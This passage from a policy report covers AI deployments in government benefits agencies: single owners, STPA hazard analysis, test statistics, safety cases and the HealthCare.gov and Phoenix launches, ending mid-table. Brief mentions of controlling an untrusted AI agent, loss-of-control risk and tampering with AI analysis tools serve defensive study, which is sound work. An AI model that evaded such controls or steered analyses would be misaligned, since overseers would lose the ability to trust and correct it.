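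The bottleneck objection is strong against one owner for all of an agency's AI. Veterans Affairs had 90 deployed high-impact uses in April 2026, so one official spending two days a year on each would need 180 working days. The objection is much weaker against one owner per deployment, which is how Britain assigns owners to its projects. An agency could also let a junior manager own a tool that only drafts meeting agendas and reserve senior executives for tools that can affect payments or eligibility. Neighboring owners would still have to deal with risks that cross between their deployments, and under the benefits department's letter, its owner is expected to work with the leaders of related programs.

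The objection that an owner will become an advocate for launch is harder to answer. A British senior responsible owner has to champion the project as well as own its risks. Meg Hillier, who chaired Parliament's Public Accounts Committee when it reported on troubled programs, said it can be hard for officials in charge of risky projects to admit "when it is time to change direction". An owner who has promised savings to ministers has a reason to interpret a doubtful test result favorably.

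The best reply is to keep the checks separate and give one owner only the final decision. Security, privacy and AI staff would make their own findings, and the owner could not edit those findings or override a specialist's refusal. The owner could still refuse a tool that every specialist had approved. US agencies could do this under the current rules, since OMB's 2025 memorandum leaves all officials with their existing authority. At the benefits agency, the authorizing official could still refuse the ATO, and the deputy head could refuse to launch because nobody had tested the tool with a forged letter.

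An eager owner could still pressure the specialists before they report. The agency can make this harder by having the specialists send their findings to the agency head and the owner at the same time, and by keeping the owner out of decisions about their pay and promotion.

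## Reviewing the assembled system before launch

If the deputy head refuses to launch the assistant because nobody has tested it with a forged letter, someone then has to arrange the test. An *integrated deployment review* is one review of the assembled system in its real setting, which the agency carries out before launch and repeats after important changes. It has five steps:

1. Decide whether the deployment needs a review.
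2. List every connection and permission.
3. Work out how the parts could cause harm together.
4. Test the parts together.
5. Write down what remains unknown.

The agency can do much of this within the testing that OMB already requires for high-impact AI. The main change is that reviewers follow each output through the other systems until it reaches a person or a payment, instead of stopping at the assistant's answer. The deployment's owner should commission the review, and each connected office should send someone who uses its system every day, because a payments clerk, for example, will probably know more than a manager about what happens when a payment is late.

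### Which deployments need one

A tool needs a review if a mistake in its output could affect a decision about someone's money, rights or safety, even by way of another system. An assistant that drafts meeting agendas doesn't need one. Many tools are harder to classify, and a short description can make a tool sound more harmless than it is. The benefits agency's assistant summarizes files, but it also saves the summaries in the case file, where other software can read them. Officials who can't tell where a tool's output goes should list its connections before deciding whether it needs a review.

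### Listing connections and permissions

The agency probably has a diagram of the six systems the assistant connects to. Reviewers also need to find out who uses what the assistant writes.

| System | The assistant can read | The assistant can write | Who uses what it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case files | The history of each claim | Summaries | Caseworkers and the fraud unit's software |
| Documents | Letters, forms and evidence | Nothing | – |
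| Email | Messages from claimants | Draft replies | Claimants, once a caseworker sends them |
| Identity records | Names, addresses and phone numbers | Nothing | – |
| Fraud flags | Current flags | Nothing | – |
| Payments | Amounts and bank accounts | Proposed changes | Caseworkers, who approve or reject them |

The assistant has no permission to change fraud flags. But the fraud unit's software reads the case files every night, so a summary can still lead to a flag. The case-file team and the fraud unit each approved one connection and had no reason to notice this route.

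Reviewers should take the assistant's permissions from the live settings, because a developer may have widened its access during a trial and forgotten to change it back. They should also record how staff would undo a mistake in anything the assistant writes, and how long that would take.

Some interactions would not appear in a diagram of the system's connections. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car rental company in Washington state that installed an antitheft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The device worked well until customers took the cars on ferries, whose movement set it off. The cars were stuck aboard until tow trucks arrived. The company might have found the problem by asking where its customers went. The benefits agency could similarly ask caseworkers to show reviewers how they handle letters on a busy day.

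### Connections that cross organizations

The list should mark every connection that leaves the agency, because the agency can't order another organization to run a test or make a repair. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) bases its framework on this distinction. The Gradient Institute wrote it for Australia's industry department, which published it that August without committing the government to any particular action. The framework covers systems in which two or more AI agents can affect one another's actions.

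| Who governs the agents | What an organization can do about a failure |
|---|---|
| One organization governs them all ("singular governance") | Test, change or stop the whole system |
| Several organizations follow shared rules ("federated governance") | Control its own agents, and rely on the agreement for joint tests, shared records and disputes |
| Nobody has authority over them all ("open environments") | Treat every outside agent as possibly hostile and limit what its own agents can do |

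A reviewer loses the most between the first row and the second. In the second row, no participant can test the whole system alone, and once an agent has made a binding commitment to another organization or sent it data, the agent's owner can't undo that without the other organization's help. Reid and colleagues recommend joint tests in a shared environment. Where that is impossible, an organization can build stand-ins for the other agents, but the results depend on its guesses about how the other organizations built theirs.

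The benefits agency appears to belong in the first row because it runs all six connected systems, and Reid and colleagues count an agent that a vendor runs for a customer as part of the customer's deployment. But they define "organization" as any unit with its own authority, even a division or a team. If the benefits division and the fraud unit answer to different executives, and neither can order the other to make a repair, the agency is closer to the second row. Naming an owner with authority over both would move it back to the first.

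If a claimant uses a personal AI agent to write to the agency, the system also includes an agent that the agency does not govern.

The framework is a limited guide to this deployment. It deals with interactions between AI agents, but the assistant exchanges information mostly with ordinary software and caseworkers, so parts of it apply only by analogy. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, few were deliberately connecting agents, so there was little experience to draw on. They offer possible safeguards and leave each organization to choose among them.

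### STPA and the wrong summary

Reviewers can use *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), a form of hazard analysis that grew out of Leveson's accident model, to work out how the parts could cause harm together. Analysts start from the harm and work back to the commands that could cause it. Checking the 21 pairs of systems one at a time is a good start, but it can miss a hazard that arises only when three systems interact.

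Suppose a claimant writes that she stopped working at a bakery on March 3. The assistant writes in its summary that she *started* working there on March 3. That night the fraud unit's software reads the summary in her case file, finds an undeclared job and flags her claim. The payment system holds payments on flagged claims, so she can't pay her rent. No caseworker approved the hold, because the assistant never proposed a change to her payment.

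The first of STPA's four steps is to define the purpose of the analysis. Analysts list the *losses* to avoid, such as a claimant going without money she is entitled to. Then they list the *hazards*, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in bad enough conditions. Here the hazard is that the agency withholds a payment from someone entitled to it. "The assistant misreads a letter" is a cause, so it does not belong on this list. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing no more than about seven to ten hazards and turning each into a rule against it, such as that the agency must not withhold payments from people entitled to them. A second rule can cover violations of the first, for instance by requiring staff to discover the mistake and pay within two days.

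Next, analysts draw the *control structure*, which shows each controller (a person, a team or a program), the commands it can give and the information it gets back.

| Controller | Commands it can give | Information it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Approve a proposal or correct a case file | Summaries, letters and calls from claimants |
| Fraud unit's software | Flag a claim, which holds the payment | Case files, including the summaries |
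| Fraud investigator | Remove a flag | Flags and case files |

The structure already shows that the claimant will call her caseworker, who can't remove the flag, and that the investigator who can remove it will never hear from her. Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the structure sometimes exposes such flaws before any further analysis.

In the third step, analysts look for *unsafe control actions*, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in some circumstances. They consider four ways in which each command can be unsafe. For the command to hold a payment, these are:

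| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The software does not flag a claim after a thief changes the bank account |
| Someone or something gives it | The software flags the claim of a person who is entitled to the money |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The software flags the claim after the thief has the money |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The flag stays on after the claimant proves that her job ended |

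The table also shows that if the agency switched off automatic holds, it would protect this claimant but help the thief with the forged letter. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to list an unsafe command even if a safeguard against it already exists, because the safeguard may fail when it is needed.

The last step is to write *loss scenarios*, which explain why an unsafe command might occur or why a safe one might have no effect. The fraud software might flag the claim because nothing in the case file distinguishes the assistant's summary from a caseworker's note. If the software kept a copy of the old summary, it might flag the claim even after a caseworker has corrected the summary. Or an investigator might remove the flag an hour after the week's payments have gone out. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, acknowledges that newcomers may get stuck at this point and proposes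 a more formal way to write scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

### Which safeguard stops it, and who pays

The scenarios suggest several repairs, which differ in how much they achieve and whose budget they come from.

| Safeguard | Effect on the wrong hold | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| A more accurate assistant | Fewer wrong summaries, but each one can still stop a payment | Benefits division, through the vendor's contract |
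| Fixed fields in place of free text, such as "job started" or "job ended" | Fewer misunderstandings between systems, but the assistant can still fill in the wrong field | Benefits division |
| An investigator reads the original letter before a flag based on a summary can hold a payment | Stops it, if the investigator reads the letter correctly | Fraud unit |
| A direct line from claimants to investigators | A shorter delay, but the payment still stops | Fraud unit |

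Reid and colleagues strongly favor fixed fields when agents pass work to one another. In their example, one agent asks another to book a flight but leaves out the departure airport. If the request is free text, the second agent guesses and books from the wrong city, whereas an empty field on a form makes it stop and ask. Fixed fields work well for catching missing information, but they wouldn't catch the error in the bakery summary, because nothing in that summary is missing.

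The investigator's check is the safeguard that breaks the chain. If 120 flags a week rest on a summary and each letter takes ten minutes to find and read, the check takes 20 hours a week, about half a full-time job. The fraud unit would have to provide those hours, while the summaries save time for the benefits division, so the head of the fraud unit could reasonably refuse.

A cheaper fix is to label the assistant's summaries so that the fraud software skips them. The fraud unit would pay for this once instead of every week, but it might miss some genuine leads.

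The deputy head can settle the matter by moving money from the benefits division to the fraud unit, if both report to the deputy head. If the fraud unit reports to someone else, the agency has named an owner who can't order the repair, and it should find that out before launch.

### What 300 clean tests show

For a joint test, staff connect copies of the seven systems, fill them with invented claimants and send in letters whose correct result they know. They check the final payment as well as the summary. The test letters should include the forged letter and the bakery letter.

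Suppose testers also send in 300 ordinary letters, chosen at random to represent real ones, and nothing goes wrong. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If each letter fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n* when *p* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 tests, the limit is about 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, 300 letters would all pass less than 5% of the time.

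If the agency receives 20,000 letters a week, a failure rate of up to 1% means that up to 200 of them could go wrong. The real number may be far smaller, or even zero, but the agency can't establish that with 300 tests. It would need 3,000 tests without a failure to bring the limit down to 20 letters a week. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%, or some 320 letters.

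To learn more about the safeguards, Reid and colleagues suggest deliberately corrupting the information that passes between parts, delaying responses and making some components unavailable, then watching whether the system contains the fault. The benefits agency could add 50 wrong summaries, written to resemble the assistant's real mistakes, to the copied case files. If investigators catch all 50, the limit on the share they miss is 3/50, or 6%. Combining the two limits gives 20,000 × 1% × 6%, or about 12 wrong holds a week.

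That multiplication is valid only if the letters the assistant gets wrong are no harder for investigators than other letters. The assistant and investigators may well both get a smudged or badly worded letter wrong.

### When errors come in groups

The 3/*n* rule also fails if the tests are not independent. Suppose the 300 letters came from 30 standard templates, ten letters from each, and the assistant handles all the letters from one template alike. The agency has effectively run only 30 tests, and the limit is about 10%, or 2,000 letters a week.

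Letters from one template may be only partly alike. Statisticians often estimate the effective number of tests by dividing the actual number, *n*, by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the size of each group and *r* is the correlation within it. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, 300 letters count as about 55 independent ones. The limit is then about 5.5%, or 1,100 letters a week. This is a rough guide when failures are rare, but it is better than treating the letters as independent.

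Errors can also arrive together after launch. An average error rate of 1% might mean 200 wrong summaries every week, or none for months until a large employer changes its letters and thousands of summaries go wrong in a few days. The fraud unit could cope with the first pattern but probably not the second.

Using a second AI model to check the first may help less than the agency expects. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If the agency uses a model to grade the test results, people should check a sample of its grades against the original letters.

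### When real letters differ from the test

Suppose that a tenth of real letters are handwritten and that the testers used only typed ones. The clean run then limits failures among the 18,000 typed letters to about 180 a week, but sets no limit for the 2,000 handwritten ones, so in the worst case 2,180 letters a week could go wrong. The agency can deal with this by testing about 300 letters of each important kind, or by keeping handwritten letters away from the assistant until it has tested them.

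People may also behave differently during the test than after launch. An investigator who knows about the trial may read letters more carefully than one with a long queue, so part of the test should run at a normal workload, with investigators unaware of which summaries are false.

A random sample cannot put an upper limit on deliberate fraud, because a thief can try many versions of a letter and then keep sending the one that works. So the agency needs testers who try to fool the system and have enough time to learn from their failures.

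Reid and colleagues list the gap between tests and real use as an open problem for systems with several agents. The number of possible situations grows quickly with the number of agents, and the same starting point can lead to different results, so testers have to repeat each case. Most existing methods therefore rely on simplified simulations. Testing is easier for the benefits agency because it has one assistant, but it should still run the same letter more than once.

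### How well STPA finds hazards

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison with older methods, STPA has found all the hazards those methods found and many more, and has cost much less. They developed STPA, so their claim needs independent evidence.

Some of the best evidence for STPA comes from a blind comparison that Faisal Jamal and colleagues published in 2022 and that MIT includes in its collection of STPA research. Two expert teams analyzed the same industrial system, one with STPA and the other with HAZOP, a standard method in the process industry. The system had already suffered a costly incident, but neither team knew about it or the flaws behind it. The STPA team made recommendations that would have prevented the incident and that the HAZOP team missed. The test was fair, but it involved only one system and one team per method, so the STPA team may simply have been more skilled.

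MIT reports that in a 2021 project at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, staff new to STPA learned it in workshops and found real design flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. At Google, two engineers worked part-time for five months on a pilot study of service reliability. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites the study's conclusion that using STPA in advance would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

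A 2025 study of health information technology at Veterans Affairs comes closest to addressing fragmented approval. John Thomas, Leveson and two colleagues used STPA to examine how the department governs these systems, including software that advises doctors. According to MIT, they identified seven recurring weaknesses, among them inadequate oversight, feedback that staff received late or never used, and clinical rules that nobody owned. The method can therefore find gaps in an organization as well as in its software. The study does not show whether closing those gaps would reduce harm to patients.

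John Thomas helped write up all four of these studies. Aviation authorities have also taken an interest in STPA. ICAO, the UN's aviation body, includes guidance on it in *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024). Specialists from several regulators tried it on real systems for Thomas and Van Houdt's *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (2024). This shows that experienced safety staff consider the method usable, but it is weaker evidence than a fall in accidents would be.

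Researchers have recently applied STPA to advanced AI. Mylius observes that the safety frameworks of leading AI companies describe workshops and discussions with experts, but no systematic method for finding hazards. When he tried STPA on a published plan for controlling an untrusted AI agent, he found causes of harm that he thinks a less structured analysis could miss. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to examine how people might lose control of advanced AI. One resulting rule is that safeguards must always match the real capabilities and autonomy of the model in use. The rule would also make sense for the benefits agency, whose vendor may replace the model with a more capable one. Both studies are demonstrations on paper, and neither measures how many hazards the analysts missed.

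On this evidence, STPA is a reasonable choice for an agency that has no method for finding interaction hazards. It is much less clear that STPA is better than another structured method used by equally capable analysts.

### Safety cases and the list of unknowns

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a main claim into smaller claims that evidence can support. For the benefits agency, the main claim might be that the assistant will cause no more than 20 wrong holds a week. One supporting claim would be that the assistant's summaries are accurate, with the 300 letters as evidence. Another would be that investigators catch inaccurate summaries, with the 50 planted errors as evidence.

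| | STPA | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How could this system cause harm? | Why should we believe that it is safe enough? |
| Result | Hazards, unsafe commands, scenarios and rules | Claims linked to evidence |
| Best time to start | While the agency can still change the design | Alongside the design, for completion before the launch decision |
| Typical weakness | A long list that does not settle whether to launch | A persuasive argument that leaves out a hazard |

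STPA and safety cases work well together. Mylius argues that nobody can be highly confident in a safety case without a systematic search for hazards, and he proposes building the case from the results of STPA. The safety case would then have to address each unsafe command that STPA identified.

Leveson is more skeptical. In white papers from 2018 and 2020 that MIT lists, she warns of the dangers of safety cases and questions the effort put into proving a system safe after it has been designed. An obvious danger is that a team assigned to argue for safety will look for evidence that supports its argument. At the benefits agency, the vendor could write an impressive case about the accuracy of the summaries without mentioning the fraud software.

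The agency can reduce this danger by asking someone outside the team to write the strongest case against launch. It should also attach a list of what the review did not settle, such as:

- how the assistant handles handwritten letters
- whether investigators will keep reading the originals when their queue grows
- how soon a determined thief would find a letter that works
- whether the results still apply after the vendor changes the model.

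Each item needs a named person to find out more and a date for doing so. The deputy head can make a decision based on "We tested no handwritten letters, and about 2,000 arrive each week," but not on "Further monitoring may be necessary."

### Keeping the review in proportion

The most serious objection is cost. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes STPA as labor-intensive and treats its cost, rather than its value, as the main obstacle to wider use. This seems to conflict with Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA costs much less than older methods, but both may be right. An aircraft maker already pays for extensive hazard analysis and might save money by switching to STPA, while an agency that has never done hazard analysis would have a new expense.

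Delay is also a concern. Reid and colleagues report that many AI agents never get beyond trials, because risk assessors will not approve a system whose possible actions they cannot list. The usual response is to restrict the agent to a narrow task, which makes it easier to assess but less useful. If every deployment had to wait for a full review, staff might give up on useful tools or use them without approval.

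An agency can avoid most of this by matching the review to the possible harm. These rules are one way to do it:

| What the tool can do | Review before launch |
|---|---|
| Produce drafts that a person reads and no other system uses | None, but someone records the reason |
| Write to records that other systems or offices use, where mistakes are easy to reverse | The list of connections, a half-day meeting on unsafe commands and a few dozen joint tests |
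| Affect payments, eligibility, rights or safety, even indirectly | All four steps of STPA, at least 300 joint tests for each important kind of case, and planted errors |
| Do any of these through another organization's systems | The same review, plus an agreement on joint tests, access to records and who can stop the connection |

The deputy head can also set a time limit for the review. Analysts can apply STPA in stages, beginning with the worst losses, and can start before the agency has built every connection. If they work while the security and privacy offices do their checks, the review may add little to the total wait. When time runs out, they should report what they found and what they did not get to.

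AI tools can do some of the work, such as suggesting scenarios, but they also introduce hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to these tools and identifies several. Someone could tamper with a system's description to steer the analysis, for example, or the tool could email a report that still contains unresolved errors. People who know the connected systems should therefore check the tool's list of scenarios and add to it.

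The remaining objection, that no review can foresee everything, is true and is a good reason to spend part of the budget on safeguards that work without an accurate prediction. One is the two-day wait before a change of bank account. Another is a daily cap on how many payments the fraud software can hold because of summaries. If it normally holds about 24 each working day, the agency could set the cap at 50 and have a person check any further holds before those payments stop. If an employer's new letter had confused the assistant, the cap would have limited the damage even though nobody at the review had anticipated the problem.

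## Deciding whether to launch

When the review period ends, the deputy head of the benefits agency has test results, the specialists' findings and a list of unknowns, and must decide whether caseworkers should start using the assistant. An agency can easily skip this decision, because once every office has signed off and a launch date is set, the tool will go live unless someone stops it. Official inquiries describe how the US government's insurance website, HealthCare.gov, and the Canadian government's Phoenix payroll system went live before they were ready. Neither was an AI tool, but each depended on several offices and on software that had to work together.

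### HealthCare.gov and its three authorizations

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 called for online marketplaces where people could compare and buy health insurance. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), built HealthCare.gov, which served 36 states in its first year. The site broke down when it opened on October 1, 2013. To find out why, the HHS Office of Inspector General (2017) interviewed 86 people and searched about 2.5 million documents.

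The inspectors found that CMS had never clearly named a "business owner" with overall responsibility. Policy staff were in one division and technical staff in another, while other divisions handled contracts, money and communications. When the inspectors asked who had led the project, staff named four divisions, and several pointed to vacant posts. In late 2011, the White House's chief information officer had recommended appointing a single chief executive. In early 2013, CMS gave the role to its chief operating officer, who already had a large job, and did not formally announce the appointment.

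A project like this also needs a systems integrator, a firm or team that makes sure the parts fit together. CMS's technical leaders thought CMS was doing this itself, but staff and contractors later said that few people there had the experience to do it.

CMS received 18 written warnings about the project between July 2011 and July 2013. One consulting firm's reports went only to technical staff and another's only to senior officials, which is an example of what Vaughan called structural secrecy. By the summer of 2013, technical staff were also holding back bad news, largely because they believed they would succeed in the end.

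Each main part of the site had its own ATO:

| Part | What it did | Main contractor | ATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account system | Created accounts and verified identities | QSSI | Three years, signed March 22, 2013 |
| Data hub | Checked applicants' details with other agencies | QSSI | Three years, signed September 6, 2013 |
| Core marketplace | Determined eligibility and enrolled people in plans | CGI Federal | Six months, signed September 27, 2013 |

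The account system was the first bottleneck on launch day, although it had held a full ATO for half a year. An ATO covers security, and the system failed for lack of capacity. QSSI, which built it, had not known that every visitor would have to use it. The company had expected many people to look at plans through a separate shopping tool, without creating an account. CMS postponed that tool, and its officials later said that the tool would have required an account anyway.

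CMS never finished testing the site end to end because the parts arrived too late. A test with a realistic number of simulated visitors would probably have exposed the misunderstanding.

### The memorandum of September 27

Teresa Fryer, CMS's chief information security officer, told the House Oversight Committee that on September 20 she had recommended refusing HealthCare.gov an ATO. A week later, two other CMS officials, James Kerr and Henry Chao, sent a memo to the agency's head, Marilyn Tavenner. They wrote that the security assessment was "only partly completed" and that the resulting uncertainty could be considered a high risk, according to CBS News' *HealthCare.gov had "inherent security risks" 4 days before launch*. Computerworld reports that testers had successfully checked different versions of the system during development but had never tested all the security controls in one complete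 version.

The chief information officer usually signs CMS's ATOs, but Tavenner and two colleagues decided that someone more senior should sign this one because of the risk and the publicity, so Tavenner did. Three senior technical officials signed the page with the plan for reducing the risk, according to Associated Press' *HealthCare.gov security issues surface* (2013). The ATO lasted six months. CMS had to set up a dedicated security team, report progress every week and complete a full security assessment within 60 to 90 days of opening.

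Chao, a leading official on the project, told congressional investigators that he had been unaware of a September 3 memo authorizing a key component despite at least two high-risk findings, according to Nextgov's *HealthCare.gov launched with security risks, documents show* (2013).

Tavenner's ATO worked fairly well as a conditional approval of the site's security. It had a stated risk, a named signer, conditions and an end date. At a January 2014 hearing, published as the House Oversight Committee's *HHS' Own Security Concerns About HealthCare.gov* (2014), Fryer testified that independent testers had completed the full assessment on December 18, 78 days after the launch, with no high-risk findings still open. No attack on the site had succeeded, and she was ready to recommend a new ATO. This does not prove that Tavenner was right to accept the risk, because she may have been lucky.

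But those conditions did not cover whether people would be able to buy insurance. CMS's leaders never formally discussed postponing the launch, so they never had to weigh that question against the launch date. On September 26, CMS discovered that the site could handle far fewer simultaneous visitors than planned, and asked its hosting company to double the capacity in 72 hours. On October 1, the site had 250,000 simultaneous visitors, five times as many as CMS had expected. Outages began within two hours, and six people managed to choose a plan that day.

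### Deadline, difficulty or management

The Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee concluded that officials had disregarded security warnings because they were "obsessed" with an arbitrary launch date. Others read the same memorandum differently. It described both the security risks and a plan for reducing them. At a November 2013 hearing, published as the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Security of HealthCare.gov* (2015), the Republican chairman, Tim Murphy, cited the memorandum as evidence that CMS's leaders knew of the risks, while Diana DeGette, the senior Democrat, pointed to the plan.

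The HHS Office of Inspector General found that CMS prioritized opening on time over testing. Some staff wrongly believed that the law required the site to work by October 1, when it required only that insurance coverage begin by January 1, 2014. But the inspectors could not establish why senior leaders had not understood how serious the problems were. Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, said that no one had advised her to delay, according to InformationWeek's *HealthCare.gov Faced Security Risks, Feds Were Told*. That may well be true, since Fryer had taken her objection to IT officials.

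Several officials who joined after the launch thought the project's difficulty was as much to blame as its management. The site was complex, its future funding was uncertain, and CMS did not know until early 2013 how many states the site would serve. The inspectors acknowledged these difficulties but considered the lack of clear leadership the most critical problem.

For the data hub, QSSI used the same unfamiliar database software as CGI Federal and worked under the same divided management. But QSSI hired enough specialists and did not report the trouble that CGI Federal had. Good staffing could therefore make up for poor management within a single part of the site. It did not keep QSSI's account system from failing, because the company lacked information about the site as a whole.

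### How much one team explains the repair

CMS had the site working much better within two months. On October 22 the health department announced a new leader for the repair. CMS hired QSSI as systems integrator and brought policy staff, technical staff and contractors together in one operations center, where managers assigned work by skill rather than employer. Before the launch, each contractor had been able to monitor only its own system. The site was working 42% of the time in early November and over 90% by the end of the month.

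Much else changed in those weeks. Engineers from leading technology companies joined, CMS bought monitoring tools and more computing capacity, and a 16-day government shutdown ended. Real visitors had also shown where the site failed. CMS postponed some features, including the website for small businesses. The repaired site could handle more than 35,000 simultaneous visitors and put people in an online waiting room when it was full. On the last day to sign up for coverage starting in January, it had 49,156 simultaneous visitors.

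Having a single team probably made the other changes more effective, because the engineers needed someone to decide what to fix first and policy staff to explain what the software was supposed to do. But CMS made all the changes at once, so it's unclear from this case how much the team contributed to the recovery. The repair also had several layers of managers and advisers rather than one chain of command. Everyone the inspectors interviewed about this period said it had worked well, though people who took part in a successful repair may remember it as better than it was.

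### Phoenix and the executives who owned it

In February 2016, Canada's government began moving its 290,000 employees from a 40-year-old payroll system to Phoenix, which Public Services and Procurement Canada had built with IBM's help. The department had also moved the pay work of 46 departments and agencies to a central office in Miramichi, New Brunswick. The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) called the project an "incomprehensible failure" of management and oversight. Sums below are in Canadian dollars.

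Phoenix, unlike HealthCare.gov, had clear owners. The documents approving the project made its three executives responsible for deciding whether to launch. In 2012 IBM told the department that Phoenix would cost $274 million, but the approved budget was $155 million. The executives did not ask for more money. They removed or postponed more than 100 important functions, including the processing of back pay, and decided not to test some others.

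The auditors checked 111 of the 984 functions that the department had said it needed at launch. Thirty were missing, and a fifth of the other 81 had failed their tests and not been retested. The department had also not tested the system as a whole. A pilot in one department might have revealed the problems, but the executives canceled it in June 2015 because Phoenix had major defects and rescheduling would have delayed the launch. The defects justified postponing the pilot and, even more so, the launch.

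Shortly before the launch, two outside firms assessed whether Phoenix was ready. The first, S.i. Systems, was not independent, because the executives had authority over its reviewers, helped write their questions and approved a list of interviewees drawn only from project staff. Its reviewers concluded that Phoenix was ready, despite their concerns about security and untested backup plans.

The Treasury Board Secretariat, a central government office, had hired the second firm, Gartner, which warned that Phoenix might not pay people accurately or on time. Gartner recommended starting with a few departments that had simple pay needs and running the old system alongside the new one. The executives did not consider Gartner's findings before the launch.

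Fourteen departments and agencies also raised significant concerns in January 2016. The department's representatives then assured more than 30 senior officials from across government that it had solved the problems or had ways to deal with them. On February 18 the executives told their deputy minister, the department's top civil servant, that everything was ready. The briefing documents mentioned none of the significant problems. The deputy minister had no independent source of information, because he heard about the project only from the executives, and the department's internal auditors had never audited it. Phoenix went live in the first 34 departments and agencies six days after the briefing, and nobody had documented the decision to launch.

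About 51% of employees had an error in their April 19, 2017 pay, compared with 30% a year earlier, when only the first group had switched. By June 2017, outstanding overpayments and underpayments totaled more than $520 million. By 2018 the failure had cost the government hundreds of millions of dollars, and the auditors expected repairs to take years, so the cost will have grown since.

The auditors found that functions were missing, the pilot was canceled and the briefing was incomplete. They also inferred that independent advice could have led to a different decision, which is plausible but impossible to prove. They did not go as far as saying that the executives lied, because they doubted that the executives fully understood the problems.

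The tight budget explains many of the cuts, but not why the executives never asked for more money. The staffing plan is another partial explanation. The 460 pay advisers in Miramichi could each handle about 150 employees' files, or about 69,000 in all. They already had 92,000 when the executives gave them another 92,000. Unfinished pay requests were piling up before Phoenix, so even good software might have disappointed.

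Phoenix is strong evidence that naming an owner is not enough. Its executives had the power to refuse and had received the warnings, but they also controlled what their superior heard.

### What two failures cannot show

Neither inquiry can show how often divided approval leads to failure. Suppose agencies launch 100 systems, 80 under divided approval and 20 under a single owner, and a tenth of each group fails. Eight of the ten failures will have had divided approval, and inquiries into them may well find gaps between offices. Divided approval would look dangerous even though it had made no difference. Investigators would have to study the 90 successes as well to discover this, but governments rarely investigate launches that went well.

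Warnings are hard to interpret for the same reason. A successful project of that size might also receive a dozen written warnings, so eighteen is less damning than it sounds. CMS had launched the website for Medicare's drug plan three weeks late and had fixed that program's early problems quickly. An official who remembered this had some reason to expect HealthCare.gov to survive a bad start.

People also judge decisions differently once they know the result. The inspectors interviewed officials after the site had failed, and chose whom to interview and which documents to read.

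The inquiries are more useful for showing how a failure happened. The inspectors could trace the account system's overload to a misunderstanding about who would use it, and the Canadian auditors could compare what the executives knew with what they told the deputy minister. An approver can look for the same weaknesses in another project without knowing how common they are.

### A launch checklist

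| Require before launch | Warning or example from the two cases | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the version that will go live | CMS's leaders asked for a live demonstration and got pictures of the software | Joint test results for the final version, with a list of everything removed or changed since each sign-off |
| Conditions that expire | CMS's security conditions had dates, and it completed the full assessment on time | Proposals to change bank accounts switch off after 90 days unless the deputy head signs again |
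| A tested way back | Phoenix's backup plan mostly assumed that Phoenix would keep running, and nobody tested it | Caseworkers process a full day's letters without the assistant |
| A refusal that is still affordable | Canada's department said it lacked the money and pay advisers to keep the old system going | The agency keeps its staff and budget for the old process until after the decision |

Evidence goes out of date if developers keep changing the software. Before HealthCare.gov's second enrollment period, CMS set October 7, 2014, as the last day for changes, except fixes for problems found in testing. That left more than five weeks before enrollment opened. The benefits agency could set a similar date and repeat any test whose result a later fix might change.

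A condition should switch something off if no one meets it. A busy team can miss a promised 90-day deadline for testing handwritten letters without consequence, but it has a good reason to finish the test if the assistant will otherwise stop accepting those letters on day 91. The conditions need to cover both the tool's main purpose and its security, which CMS's did not.

Going back to working without the assistant takes people as well as software. Suppose the assistant saves five minutes on each of the agency's 20,000 weekly letters. Without it, caseworkers would need about 1,670 more hours a week, which is the work of about 42 full-time staff. If the agency has already let those people go, it can switch the assistant off but cannot keep up with the letters. To avoid this, it could instead move them to other work for the first few months and call them back if necessary.

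A strict checklist can also do harm by delaying something people need. One health department official defended the HealthCare.gov launch by saying that people needed insurance. Often a smaller launch is best. Another official at the department later called opening the site to the whole country on the first day "a crazy idea", and Gartner had recommended starting Phoenix in a few departments. The benefits agency could begin with one office, with account changes switched off. But a small launch won't reveal problems that appear only at full size, such as the overloaded account system, so the agency would still need to test with realistic numbers.

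Refusing usually gets harder as the launch approaches. FedRAMP, for example, approved GCC High partly because agencies were already using it. The deputy head should therefore estimate the cost of a delay early and set money aside for it. The Canadian government expected Phoenix to save about $70 million a year, mostly by cutting pay staff. Delaying it by a year would have cost roughly that much in lost savings, plus the cost of keeping the project team, while the failed launch cost hundreds of millions.

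## Tracking changes, hearing warnings and stopping the system

Suppose the deputy head signs and the benefits agency's assistant goes live. The tests and sign-offs cover the assistant as it was on launch day, and it will soon start to change. Most changes will be harmless, but the agency has to learn about the others in time to retest the assistant or switch something off.

### How an approved tool changes

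The vendor can replace the model behind the assistant. An administrator can switch on a feature, as Veterans Affairs did with web search on one of its chat tools. A developer can widen the assistant's permissions to fix an urgent problem, and caseworkers can find uses that nobody planned.

| Change | Who knows first | What the agency should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the model | The vendor | The joint tests, including the forged letter |
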